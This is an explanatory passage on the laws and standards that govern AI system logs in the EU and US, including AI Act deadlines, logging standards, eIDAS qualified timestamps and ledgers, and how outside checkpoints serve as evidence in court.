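The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems, and some Internet-Drafts still give August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that date. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun, and postponed all three articles:

- to **2 December 2027** for Annex III systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring;
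- to **2 August 2028** for Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices.

Vendors that give only the first date are therefore right about only some systems. The amendment did not change the logging duties themselves. The EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not significantly changed.

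The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products, if other product laws give at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. For machinery, the Commission must now write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead, and apply them by 2 August 2028.

### The planned logging standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is close to completion. Members of the standards bodies ISO and IEC voted on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the standard had reached the final draft stage. The German standards body DIN already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page for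 *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but lists the European version as a final draft.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the earlier draft. Under that draft, systems would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. When something failed, the log would include the error, its severity, any retries and the recovery steps. The company would decide who could read, write or delete entries.

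The draft lets a company share logs with a third party that has permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and eventual deletion. An evidence custodian holding full records would have to meet these conditions. They would matter much less for a witness, which sees only checkpoints. The draft also has no fixed format for entries, so two companies could both follow it and still have trouble matching their records of the same transaction.

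A second standard, the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), adapts this work to the AI Act. CEN sent the draft out for comment in May 2026. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, in enough detail for an authority or provider to check that it operated as approved. It also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a log could record that a required approval never arrived.

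The CEN draft could also require keeping logs for much longer than six months. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs would have to last until someone could identify the harm and attribute it, which might take years for a medical system.

CEN plans to publish its standard on 30 May 2027, and the European version of the ISO/IEC standard is planned for 14 June. Companies would then have less than six months before the first duties begin. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching parts of the Act. But the standards are voluntary, so even if a final version called for outside anchoring, a company could try to show compliance in another way.

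### What European courts presume

The EU's eIDAS regulation gives "qualified" timestamps, which come from outside providers under government supervision, a legal status that ordinary timestamps lack. Courts presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the stamped data has not changed since. Anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence against it.

A court cannot reject an ordinary timestamp just because it is electronic or unqualified. But the company presenting it must convince the court that the timestamp is reliable.

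Suppose the bank obtains a qualified timestamp for a checkpoint, and two years later presents record 4 with an inclusion proof. The presumption covers the checkpoint, which is what the authority stamped. The bank still has to explain, probably through an expert, how the proof connects record 4 to the checkpoint. The presumption also doesn't help against a split view, because the bank can get both versions of its log stamped.

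#### Qualified ledgers

A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added qualified electronic ledgers. A court presumes that the records in such a ledger are unaltered and in a unique, accurate chronological order. The ledger must meet four requirements:

- one or more qualified providers create and manage it;
- it establishes where each record came from;
- it puts the records in a unique chronological order;
- it makes any later change immediately detectable.

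The definition does not depend on blockchain technology, so a Merkle-tree log could qualify. A public blockchain that anyone can help run would have difficulty meeting the first requirement. If the bank enters only its checkpoints in a qualified ledger, the presumption covers the checkpoints but not the bank's own log.

The amendment required the European Commission to name reference standards for ledgers by 21 May 2025. For a ledger to be qualified, its provider must also pass an audit by an accredited assessor, obtain approval from its national supervisor and appear on the national trusted list specifically for ledgers. A company already approved for timestamps needs separate approval to run a qualified ledger. A verifier should therefore check that the ledger is on the trusted list before relying on the presumption.

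Supervision continues after approval, with a new audit at least every two years. Qualified providers must have a plan for closing down and keep the records that courts may need afterwards. If a provider breaks its duties and causes damage, the court presumes that the provider acted intentionally or negligently unless the provider proves otherwise. These rules address several weaknesses of private anchor services, especially what happens after a bankruptcy.

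The legal presumptions under eIDAS may not be available to a closed group, because the regulation excludes services used only within a closed system under an agreement between defined participants. If 20 banks set up a timestamp service only for one another, it would probably fall outside the regulation, but they could buy timestamps from a qualified provider instead. eIDAS also has no category for witnesses or quorums, so five cosignatures carry no special presumption that a bank has shown everyone the same log.

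#### The cost of a missing log

New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. An injured person generally has up to ten years from the product's release to bring a claim. A provider that deletes its logs after six months may therefore comply with the AI Act and still lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

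### Frontier AI laws in the United States

California and New York regulate the developers of the largest AI models instead of the many businesses that use AI. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In California, developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's law gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred.

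The duties to keep records are narrower. California lets developers remove sensitive passages from the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep detailed test records while a model was in use and for five years afterwards. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Neither state requires developers to record every action an agent takes or to deposit their logs with an outside party.

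An incident report can work as a crude anchor because it gives the state a dated account that the developer cannot later change. If the report included the latest checkpoint from the developer's log, investigators could check whether the developer had since altered any records the checkpoint covers. The checkpoint would add only a few lines to a report the state would receive anyway.

No federal statute in force requires AI companies in general to deposit their logs with an outside party. A law requiring outside testing would not necessarily change this, since an evaluator can test a model without holding any record of what the model does later.

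Securities regulation offers a closer precedent. Federal rules require stockbrokers to keep certain electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a timestamped trail of every change and deletion. Brokers also used to need a third party that could retrieve the records and promised to supply them to regulators. Since 2023, a senior executive of the broker can make that promise instead.

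### Hashes as evidence in American courts

American federal courts have no general equivalent of the eIDAS presumption. Normally, the party presenting a record must show that it is what that party says it is. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify in writing that copied data matches the original, usually after comparing hashes, so that no witness has to testify about it at trial. The other side must get advance notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

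Comparing the hashes of the source and the copy does not detect changes made before the copying. If the bank alters record 4 in March and an expert copies the log in June, the hashes will match because both logs contain the altered record. A checkpoint that an outside service received in January would reveal the change.

A related rule, 902(13), lets a qualified person certify that a system produces accurate results. An anchor service could use such a certificate to explain its receipts. Neither rule establishes that a record's contents are true, and the other side can still object that a statement in the record is hearsay, such as a manager's explanation of why an agent received permission to act.

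Vermont has gone further in its state courts. Under a 2016 law, a properly certified blockchain record is presumed to be authentic and its recorded date is presumed to be correct. The law explicitly does not extend the presumption to the truth of the record's contents.

An outside checkpoint can also help to show that records are missing, though it cannot show why they are missing. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party loses electronic evidence that it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence cannot be replaced. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party.

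### Where anchoring is required

None of these laws requires a company to anchor its AI logs. A company needs an outside provider only if it wants the benefits of a qualified timestamp or ledger.

| Rules | Must the company's log be tamper-evident? | Must an outsider hold it? | What an anchor can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Evidence that the log a regulator receives is the original |
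| eIDAS | No | No | A presumption about time and integrity, if the service is qualified |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | No | No | Support for the account in an incident report |
| US rules for stockbrokers | Changes must be traceable or impossible | No | A check on the broker's own storage |
| US federal evidence rules | No | No | Evidence from before the expert made the copy |

The laws don't specify how often to anchor a log, how many witnesses to use, whose keys to accept or how to match records between companies, so the parties have to settle these points by contract. A hospital in the EU could, for example, require its AI vendor to obtain a qualified timestamp for a checkpoint every hour, give the hospital a copy immediately and keep the underlying records for ten years, as far as data protection law allows. The contract could also say what happens if a timestamp is late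 or a record is missing.
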